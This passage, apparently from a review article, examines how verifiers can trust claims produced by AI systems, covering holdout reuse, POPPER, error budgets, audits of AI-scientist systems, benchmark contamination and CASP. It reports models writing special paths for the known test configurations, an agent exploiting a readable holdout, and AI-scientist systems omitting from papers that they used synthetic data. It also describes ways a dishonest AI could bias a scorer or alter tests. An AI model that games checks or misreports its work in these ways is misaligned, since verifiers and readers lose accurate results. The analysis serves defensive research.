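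The attack fails if the proposer can't list the possible cases. If no single value of a parameter has a probability above μ, and a program has special paths for at most L values, the expected inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/N). Kyber and similar methods use only a few standard moduli, so a program can have a path for each. An input size drawn from 100,000 roughly equally likely values is much harder to guess. With 2,048 cases, 128 special paths and σ = 50, the limit is then less than one point. Two of the hidden sizes in the study, 192 and 1,536, exposed special paths because the models had written them for powers of two.

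This result covers only programs that name particular values. A program can instead divide sizes into ranges and treat each range differently, or use a strategy that suits the measured data in general. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack based on ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one based on individual values. A hidden test therefore guards against special paths only if the proposer can neither learn its contents nor enumerate the possibilities. To expose strategies that fit the measured data too closely, the verifier must also vary the data and the conditions under which the program runs.

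### Why the results differ

| Study | Feedback | Reused test cases | Final test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | One score or one bit per model | Thousands, drawn at random | Same distribution | Little overfitting without direct access to the cases |
| Sun and colleagues | Accuracies, or only promotion decisions | 2,000 or 10,000, drawn at random | Same distribution | Final gains overstated by less than half a point on average |
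| Gallego | Speed and correctness on each configuration | About three, chosen by hand | A different configuration | 16 of 53 wins failed |

The amount of feedback doesn't explain the difference. An exact accuracy on 5,000 cases carries about 12 bits, so 200 rounds provide about 2,500 bits, while the kernel models received about 1,900 bits in ten rounds by Gallego's count. But an overall accuracy doesn't show which of the 5,000 cases a model got wrong. The kernel models saw a separate result for each configuration, and their programs could detect which configuration they were running, so a special path for each of the three known configurations would take only a few lines of code.

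Even with the same feedback, using fewer cases can inflate the measured gain more. In the forest experiment, the best-of-eight rule overstated its gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 cases and by 0.15 points with 10,000. Three hand-picked configurations give a program hardly any variety to average over, and a special path for one of them can raise the whole score.

The final tests also measured different things. In the first two studies, a model that did well on the reused cases without overfitting to them would do equally well on the final test. The kernel programs faced conditions that the search had never measured, so a program could fail even if the model had written it on the first attempt, without feedback. The 30% failure rate therefore combines overfitting through reuse with a change in distribution. The theorems on reusing a holdout cover only the overfitting. To test a claim that a kernel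 is fast for any input size, a verifier would have to define a distribution of sizes and draw the test cases from it after the search.

The agents' instructions may have mattered less than their access to the test. In the experiment that encouraged overfitting, Claude exploited the holdout heavily once it could read the cases. But Bertran and colleagues changed the instructions when they gave it access, so their experiment can't show whether access alone would have been enough. The kernel models had no instruction to exploit anything, but they could identify the measured configurations, and the loop rewarded speed only on those.

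## AI systems that test their own scientific claims

In the experiments with search agents, the researchers chose what to measure and ran the final test themselves. Some AI systems now also design the test, write the code for it and report the result. An error theorem can still hold in that case, but it depends on facts about the test that someone other than the AI has to establish.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

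Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system of language models that tests hypotheses stated in ordinary words. One example is "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signaling protein of the immune system. No single entry in a database settles such a claim, so POPPER looks for measurable consequences:

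1. A design agent receives the hypothesis, the earlier tests with their p-values, and a description of the available data tables. It proposes a test with its own null hypothesis, for instance that ZAP70's activity does not correlate with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis. POPPER discards tests with low scores.
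3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis code and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total.
5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it tries another test, up to a fixed number.

The conversion formula is e = κp^(κ−1) for a fixed κ between 0 and 1. The published numbers fit κ = 1/2, which gives e = 1/(2√p). For ZAP70, a test of physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which halved the total to 0.5. The correlation test gave 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. A third test failed to run. A test of rare gene variants gave 0.00047, and the final total was 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for α = 10%. The total would have been about 61 if the failed test had been left out, so POPPER seems to have counted the failure as a p-value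 of 1.

After the conversion, a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach a total of 10, whereas an ordinary test at the same level needs only 0.1. In return, POPPER can choose each test based on earlier results and stop as soon as the total is high enough.

### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER accepts a false hypothesis with probability at most α under three assumptions:

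- **Implication:** if the hypothesis is false, the null of every test is true.
- **Information:** the agents' training is independent of the data, and each e-value has an average of at most 1 under its null, given everything the agents have learned from earlier tests.
- **Stopping:** the decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

Huang and colleagues say that an arbitrary language model does not naturally satisfy these conditions. POPPER's program enforces the stopping rule. To satisfy the information condition, POPPER shows the design agent descriptions of the tables and a few sample rows, but not the rest of the data. The model may still have learned the contents of a public dataset in training, and could then use them to pick a test that will be significant. Huang and colleagues recommend using data that are unlikely to have been in the training set. Running a new experiment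 makes the information condition easier to satisfy.

The implication condition is the hardest to guarantee. A gene could correlate with the interleukin-2 pathway without regulating it, for example because both are active in the same immune cells. The hypothesis that the gene regulates the pathway would then be false, but so would the null hypothesis of the correlation test, and with enough data the test would reject that null almost every time. The relevance checker should catch such tests, but it is instructed to score how much evidence a test would provide, not whether the test meets the implication condition. It gave a similar correlation test for another gene, GRAP2, a score of 0.8 out of 1, even though its output included the caveat that correlation does not prove causation.

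### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with α = 10% on 86 published hypotheses from six fields (a collection called DiscoveryBench) and on hypotheses about genes that regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroys any relation between them. Power is the share of true hypotheses that a method accepts.

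| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER: false positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER: power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without the relevance checker: false positives | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values: false positives | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, does not allow for stopping early. Huang and colleagues write that POPPER's rate stayed below 10% throughout, but on DiscoveryBench it was slightly above 10%, though within the variation between runs.

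These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% for interleukin-2. The theorem is the same for both models, so Haiku must have violated its assumptions, perhaps by reporting invalid p-values. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that current agents are unreliable at choosing a statistical method and computing a p-value, though training on tasks with verified answers helps considerably.

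Shuffling also makes the test easier than real research. In real data, a gene that does not regulate interleukin-2 may still correlate with it, but shuffling removes that correlation. The measured rates therefore show that POPPER seldom finds patterns in noise, but not how often it would mistake a real correlation for regulation.

An appendix to *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* describes one false positive. The design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and got a highly significant p-value that was irrelevant to interleukin-2. Among 128 failures of all kinds, the most common causes were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and ineffective tests (28%), and in 17%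 a test broke the implication condition. Huang and colleagues saw one case of invented information and no p-hacking, so a system can make these errors without intent to deceive.

The POPPER study also compared the system with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who each judged two interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER's error rate and power did not differ significantly from theirs, and it worked 9.7 times as fast. But only nine of the 18 hypotheses were false. Someone who accepted none of those nine could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 28% (at 95% confidence), so the study is better evidence that POPPER is faster than the experts than that it is equally reliable.

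### An error budget for many hypotheses

As with drug approvals, a limit on the false-positive rate does not ensure that most accepted hypotheses are true. If nine in ten submitted hypotheses are false, and the test accepts 10% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones, then 60% of the accepted hypotheses are false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. According to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), research on AI scientists "has not systematically assessed the reliability of findings".

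Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, addresses it with an error budget. The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all accepted ones. A program written in Haskell, a language with strict types, provides a single function for testing a hypothesis. The function obtains a p-value, compares it with the current threshold and updates the budget in one operation, so code that uses it cannot run a test without paying for it. The threshold for test t comes from a rule called LORD++:

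$$\alpha_t=\gamma_t W_0+(\alpha-W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the initial budget, and τ_j is the time of the j-th discovery. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, ... decrease and sum to 1. Each test uses part of the initial budget, and each discovery adds α − W₀ for later tests.

In a demonstration, GPT-4o wrote code for five possible improvements to a program that classifies wines. The first had a p-value of 0.00009, below its threshold of 0.00027, so it passed, which raised the next threshold to 0.00247. The second had a p-value of 0.048 and failed, although it would have passed an ordinary test at the 5% level.

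Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. Testing each hypothesis at the 5% level found 64% of the true effects, but 41% of the discoveries were false. LORD++ reduced the share of false discoveries to 1.1% but found only 29% of the true effects. The simulation generated valid p-values directly, so it tested only the accounting for multiple tests.

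### What the proofs cover

Sargsyan used Lean to prove a bound on the false discovery rate. If a p-value is valid and independent of the past, a false hypothesis passes test t with probability at most the test's threshold, α_t. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore at most the sum of the thresholds. The false discovery rate can't exceed this expected number, so both are at most W₀ if the sum of the thresholds never exceeds W₀. A separate proof in SPARK shows that rounding errors never make the remaining budget negative.

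However, LORD++ does not satisfy the theorem's condition on the sum. In the wine demonstration, the five thresholds add up to 0.0071, but W₀ was only about 0.005, judging by the first threshold. In the simulation, the thresholds must have added up to at least 0.5 on average, because LORD++ could not have found 29% of the true effects with smaller thresholds. Sargsyan treats the condition as equivalent to a budget that never goes negative, but the two differ once a discovery earns a reward. The earlier pen-and-paper proofs that Sargsyan cites allow for rewards, so LORD++ may well control the false discovery rate as intended. But the theorem that Lean checked covers a stricter rule than the one the program runs, and a proof checker can't detect that mismatch.

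The proofs also don't establish that the p-values are valid. Sargsyan's program generates a Python script that gives the AI's training code only an exploration dataset, then loads the validation data and runs a fixed t-test. This protects against accidental leaks, but a dishonest AI could get around it, because it also writes the function that scores models on the validation data and could make that function favor its own model. The AI's code runs in the same process as the script, so it might also alter the test. The Lean kernel bug of 22 July 2026 could be exploited under the same arrangement.

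Even if the AI is honest, the t-test may give a p-value that is too small unless it corrects for overlapping data. The test compares models on ten subsets of the data in each of three rounds, and these 30 comparisons reuse the same cases.

| Requirement | What enforces it | What the verifier still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds depend only on past results | Haskell's types and SPARK's analysis | That every test goes through the program |
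| The budget never goes negative | SPARK's proof | That the theorem about the budget matches the rule in use |
| p-values are valid | A fixed test function | That the test suits the data and the scorer is honest |
| p-values are independent of earlier decisions | Separate data files | Where the data came from and whether tests share cases |
| The test addresses the claim | Nothing | The null, the baseline and the meaning of the result |

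Sargsyan notes that the baseline is unprotected, because the AI could choose one so weak that any change looks like progress. *CADS* (2026) addresses this in biological screening by comparing a search that uses a language model with the same search without the model.

### An audit of two AI-scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can produce complete machine-learning papers. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, which was to decide whether a sequence of colored shapes obeys a hidden rule. To detect whether a system had looked at the test labels, they flipped 20% or 30% of those labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the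 labels.

In 20 runs of each system, Luo and colleagues found no case of training on the test data. Six runs scored above the expected maximum, one by Agent Laboratory and five by The AI Scientist v2, and three of these reached 100%. In those six runs, the systems had used only part of the supplied data or had generated their own dataset. Another Agent Laboratory run also used a synthetic dataset but scored below the maximum. The papers from these two Agent Laboratory runs didn't disclose the change, and the papers by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted it. When a paper left out that the system had generated its own data, a reader would have mistaken the score for one on the original task.

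The evidence that the systems did not peek is limited. Peeking that left a score below the maximum could have gone unnoticed, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a peeking rate of up to 14%. The AI Scientist v2 also wrote its code with o3-mini, a much weaker model than current ones.

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 did not train on the test data, but both used test scores to select which experiments to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection component five finished experiments. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose that experiment in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 31.5%, down from 82%, and in 49% of trials chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which now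 had the best test score.

The audit did not measure how much this selection inflates published results. With 10,000 test cases, choosing once among five fixed models widens the 95% margin only from 1.4 to 1.6 points. Repeated selection or a smaller test set would widen it further.

The AI Scientist v2 also favored easy benchmarks when it could see the best previous score on each. When it had to choose four of 20 benchmarks, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it could not see those scores. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four on the list. A holdout would not expose either pattern, because scores on easy benchmarks can all be accurate and still support an exaggerated claim about the method.

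Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find such flaws, some of which they had planted. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with all three, it raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code. A dishonest AI might write misleading logs, however, so the verifier's own computers should record what the AI does.

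### Reanalysis and new experiments

Fa and Culjak argue that better auditing of data analysis will not be enough, because an agent that reanalyzes a stored dataset gets no equivalent of a failed software test. They think more analyses mostly produce more plausible explanations, and that a more capable agent produces them faster. They would treat any empirical result an agent obtains without an experiment as a hypothesis. They would also require the agent to accompany every claim with its best attempt to refute it, since an agent can produce refutations as easily as support.

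Fa and Culjak credit POPPER with showing that agents can search for refutations. But POPPER's tests so far have all been analyses of stored databases, and Fa and Culjak cite the RAB39A error as an example of what can go wrong. They want agents to design experiments that would distinguish between competing explanations.

Fa and Culjak's own vitamin D demonstration is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. They allowed each agent another attempt if its first result did not match the one requested. They also told the agent looking for no correlation to ignore the survey's sampling design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The demonstration shows what a proposer can do when it chooses the analysis after seeing the data. A verifier who had fixed the analysis beforehand would have removed most of that freedom.

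Stored data can therefore refute a claim, provided that the proposer commits to the test without knowing what the data contain. POPPER's information condition makes this requirement precise. Stored data can also test a causal claim if they come from an intervention. To decide which of their gene hypotheses were true, Huang and colleagues used an earlier study in which scientists had turned genes up or down with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology. An AI that did not know those results could have tested a causal claim against them without new laboratory work.

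This reply fails for causal claims based only on observation, since new observations usually share the same confounding. A verifier also can't easily prove that an AI has never seen a public dataset. Fa and Culjak's rule is therefore sensible for causal claims not backed by an intervention and for claims that an untrusted AI tests on public data, but it is too strict for predictions tested on data the verifier has kept secret.

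Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary, because agents will eventually run automated laboratories. That would give an honest agent the experiments it lacks. If the agent were dishonest, the verifier would also have to make sure it could not influence the measurements.

### What the verifier must do itself

*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) distinguishes how to collect data efficiently from what the data are testing. A verifier can leave much of the data collection to the AI, which can suggest hypotheses and experiments and decide when to stop. In the approval procedure studied in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), the party under test picks the sample size, but the threshold on the e-value still limits false approvals.

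The verifier has to decide what the data are testing. Before any result exists, it should write down the claim, the null hypothesis and the baseline, and confirm that each test's null hypothesis would be true if the claim were false. For POPPER, this means reading at most five test descriptions per hypothesis. To save time, the verifier could read only the descriptions for hypotheses that pass, because a veto can only lower the chance of accepting any given false hypothesis. Another language model can help, but it may be too lenient. POPPER's relevance checker rated about 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters accepted 77%.

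The verifier must also get the data directly or from someone the AI can't influence, and run its own scoring code where the AI can't alter it. After each run it should compare the code with the stated test, since in the RAB39A case the proposed test was valid and the error came in afterwards. It must also record every test, including those that failed to run. Huang and colleagues warn that leaving these out can invalidate the e-value if the failures are related to the results. Unrecorded tests also undermine an error budget, because if an AI secretly tries 20 analyses on the test data and submits the best one, only one test counts against the budget.

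## Records from reused benchmarks and blind prediction contests

Machine-learning researchers have ignored much of this advice for years. Thousands of them test models on the same public benchmarks, keep whatever raises the score, and rarely record how many versions they tried. Several studies found that benchmark scores differed only slightly from true performance for image classifiers and Kaggle contests, but language models may have seen the test itself during training.

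### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labeled photographs, with 10 and 1,000 classes of object respectively. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took new images from the same sources, gave labelers the same instructions, and collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then scored models from throughout that period on the new test sets.

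Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could account for about one point of the drop.

The two likely remaining causes are that researchers had adapted their models to the old test images and that the new images were harder. Telling these apart requires comparing the drops across models. If adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. Instead, the later, better models tended to lose less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

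Recht and colleagues also showed how much the choice of images affects accuracy. For ImageNet, online workers looked at candidate photographs and selected those that showed a given object. When the researchers matched the new test set to the old one by the share of workers who selected each photograph, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old set. When they used the photographs that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. Both new sets had correct labels and came from the same website, so a seemingly minor sampling decision changed accuracy by about 14 points.

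*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in that matching. With about ten workers per photograph, each share is only a rough estimate. A photograph that 60% of all workers would select has a 38% chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. If the pool contains many such borderline photographs, matching on the estimates lets too many of them in. Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, which left 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained, give or take 1.5. Overfitting to the old images probably explains at most part of that remainder.

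The evidence doesn't completely rule out overfitting. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning on the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. The slopes above 1 are also weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test can widen the gaps between models' scores. If the new ImageNet images would have given a slope of 1.3 for models that nobody had tuned on the old ones, the observed slope of 1.1 would mean that about 15% of the measured progress was false.

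### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison, because organizers usually split one test set at random into a public part for the running scores and a private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

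The contests showed little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was under two percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive. In the four contests with the most submissions, the public and private scores of even the top tenth of entries differed by only about one point, and in one of the four these entries did better on the private part. One of these contests had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public cases. If the labels had been yes-or-no, a single attacker who received that many exact scores could have gained about 20 points on the public cases.

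Some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce gaps between public and private scores as large as those they observed. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected if tuning on the public part had an effect. In a large test set, however, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically clear.

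The five contests with large average gaps all had small or unusual test sets. In one, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people. In another, the public part held 90 cases. Roelofs and colleagues add that some organizers had not split the data at random and that entrants exploited the resulting difference. They suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set. For the busiest contest, which had 35,247 submissions, their main text gives 249,344 public cases but their appendix gives 696. If the appendix is right, the lack of overfitting there is more surprising, since so few cases offer little protection against it.

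*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots only the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so it can't show how common such gaps are. A Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson is a clearer example of deliberate tuning. One team said that it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its parameters semi-automatically. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team's public score had a sharp peak that did not appear on the private data, and the team fell from first place to eighth. Eighth out of almost 2,000 participants is still a good result, so most of the team's performance was real.

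### Would the explanations hold for a capable AI?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why ordinary use did so little harm. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out that people submit models that make much the same errors. If two models are right and wrong on the same cases, the holdout overstates or understates their accuracy by the same amount, so testing both is hardly riskier than testing one. Among 66 ImageNet models, the average pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% expected for models of the same accuracy with independent errors. For models fixed in advance, the ordinary union bound lets a verifier test about 257,000 of them on ImageNet's 50,000 images with an error of at most one percentage point, and this similarity raises the number roughly fourfold.

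An attacker can overfit with models that are even more alike. In the attack that mixes two classifiers of 90% accuracy, any two mixtures agree on about 95% of cases, yet a thousand of them produced a false gain of almost three points. The theorem Mania and colleagues prove for adaptive claims helps only if a small set of representative models can stand in for everything the analyst might submit, and the attack's final majority votes are far too varied for that. Similarity between models therefore protects the verifier only while the proposer has no reason to exploit their remaining differences.

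The number of classes is another explanation, since an attacker learns little about the right label from a wrong guess among 1,000. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* also describes attacks on ImageNet itself that start from a standard model with about 75% accuracy. The most effective one considers only the labels that the model ranks highest for each image. With two candidates per image, the attacker again faces a yes-or-no question. The best attack overfitted by about 3 points after 5,000 queries, compared with about 10 points for the random-label attack on 50,000 yes-or-no cases. A capable AI could do this on purpose, though a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do it by accident, and a better starting model would leave the AI fewer plausible labels to consider.

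*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) observes that typical analysts aren't trying to bias their results, and models how an analyst's knowledge changes with each answer. If old answers have little influence on new queries, the margin of error is close to the one for claims fixed in advance. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, fits this description in various settings. A verifier can't assume that an AI does too, because the AI can store every score and combine them all at the end. But the verifier can enforce something similar by restarting the AI at intervals without its records.

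Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community may behave like the Ladder, because people build on new records and ignore other results. An automated search that reads every score does not behave this way, but a verifier can impose the Ladder on it. The compression explanation that Bertran and colleagues tested also depends on how the agents behave, since their gains stopped being reproducible once they trained on the holdout.

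The record up to 2019 is therefore weak evidence about an AI that developers reward for its test score. It may still apply to an agent that only tries to build a good model and never sees the test cases, since the agents studied by Bertran and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues overfitted about as little as people do.

### Language models that have seen the test

The image classifiers learned from fixed training sets, but a language model learns from much of the web, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks circulate. The model may therefore have trained on the test before anyone makes a claim, and limiting the feedback afterwards won't help.

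*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of this. For each of 20 benchmarks, four public base models (models without later training as assistants) received a few solved examples and a test question, then continued the text. Some of the models wrote out other test questions along with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA.

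When the experimenters counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest, because it might have solved many of those items without having seen them. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% because it had reproduced almost every item. The adjustment can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with more tests, but only 6.1% of its items counted as leaked, probably because the match had to include HumanEval+'s own reference solutions.

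Models gain varying amounts from seeing test items in training. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on a mixture of ordinary problems and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. It averaged 42.5% when trained instead on a similar number of ordinary problems alone, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million ordinary problems. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of English and French language models whose developers deliberately added test items in the last stage of training. The gains were smaller than the developers had expected, and they think the rest of the training data limited the memorization.

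Developers usually try to remove copies of test items from their training data, but they rarely catch reworded ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose or solve benchmark problems in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these examples. The data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic benchmark's test set, an error the Olmo team has since corrected.

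Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unused half. When reworded items made up a more realistic share of the training examples, about four in every 10,000, accuracy on the unused half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing there. Spiesberger and colleagues found no rewordings of MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's original data that they searched. The experiment therefore shows that such contamination can raise scores, but not that it raised Olmo 3's published score.

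Keeping half of MuSR secret as a holdout would not have exposed this gain, because the contaminated model would have done well on the secret half too. Its score would be accurate for problems like those in MuSR, as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, but would overstate its ability to reason about anything else. To test a claim about reasoning in general, a verifier needs problems from sources that don't resemble the benchmark.

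### Newly written and modified tests

Tasks written after a model was trained can't be in its training data. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three frontier models correctly guessed a hidden part of a problem much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks, which suggests they had memorized some of the existing problems.

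Scores on old and new tasks are harder to compare because, as with ImageNet, the new tasks may be more difficult. DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its creators wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects they concern. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the older SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 led with 70%. Contamination may have raised Haiku's score on the older benchmark, but a weak model can also score zero on new tasks because they are too hard for it.

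Making small changes to existing tasks keeps the difficulty more nearly constant. The MaxxBench benchmark alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may also have made the tasks harder. Running the same comparison on a model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared would help separate the effect of added difficulty from that of earlier exposure to the tasks.

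*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro remembered hidden tests from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to an automatic judge, the model stated rules that were only in the hidden tests while solving nine of 63 tasks. Its predecessor did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for a choral harmony task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave four vocal ranges that were not in the task but were checked by the hidden test. These ranges are fairly conventional, so the model could have guessed them. Guessing would not explain another finding, by Schaeffer and Räuker, that Kimi K3.1 kept applying hidden rules after someone had edited the task to contradict them.

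### Publishing only the best score

A proposer that has never seen the test can still mislead a verifier with genuine scores by reporting only the best one. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by letting visitors choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models in private and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several models raises the best score, even when the models are identical.

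If ten identical models are scored with equal noise, the highest score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high by luck alone. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so luck would add only about 10 points. A gain of 100 points would therefore come mostly from real differences between the variants, unless each variant had received only a few dozen votes.

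Choosing the variant that voters prefer favors companies that have had more chances to learn what wins votes, though it isn't a statistical error. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes the same study's further finding that the site showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. It argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users.

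The union bound can correct for the luck only if the verifier knows how many variants a company tried. To reveal that number, the site could publish every private result. It could also discard the votes from private testing and rank the chosen model only on votes cast after its release, which would remove the luck without limiting the number of variants.

### CASP

All these tests ask questions to which someone has already published or stored the answers. CASP, the contest in protein-structure prediction, instead collects predictions before the answers become public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which laboratories can determine by methods such as X-ray crystallography. Each round works as follows:

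1. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures that they are about to determine or have not yet released.
2. The organizers publish the sequences of amino acids, and research groups submit predicted structures by a deadline.
3. Once the laboratories provide the real structures, independent assessors compare them with the predictions.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in the 2024 round, CASP16. The targets came from 56 experimental groups in 15 countries. Nobody sees the scores until the predictions are in, so groups can't use their many submissions to learn the answers, as they could with adaptive queries to a holdout.

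The 2020 round showed that AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, had largely solved the prediction of single protein chains, often with accuracy comparable to that of experiments. The result was convincing because the target structures were not yet in public databases, so the network could not have memorized them, and because its developers did not judge the predictions. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round predictors missed no fold among the single domains, the compact units that make up proteins. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see hardly any room to improve backbone predictions for single chains.

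CASP is less good at measuring small differences. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold3 did slightly better than AlphaFold2 on complexes of several proteins, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold2 generated a very large number of candidate structures. If the 101 targets were a random sample with scores from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 for one method, and 0.21 for all 200 methods at once. Comparing methods on the same targets reduces the uncertainty, but small gains may still be due to chance.

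CASP's targets are structures that some laboratory wanted to know and was able to determine, not a random sample, so a good record in CASP is weaker evidence of accuracy on proteins that are hard to study by experiment. Only two of the 101 targets in 2024 concerned proteins that move among several shapes. The assessment of single chains still found problems with incomplete sequences, irregular regions and shapes that change when chains bind to each other.

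CASP did not test an explanation of folding, because a network could predict the final shape from patterns in known proteins without representing the physical process that produces it. The contest also scores what each group submits, which may include human corrections. The Elofsson group, for instance, intervened by hand for large targets, so its scores don't measure the program alone. CASP also depends on the laboratories to keep their results from the predictors, since some laboratories may have a structure before the deadline.

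### Live forecasting benchmarks

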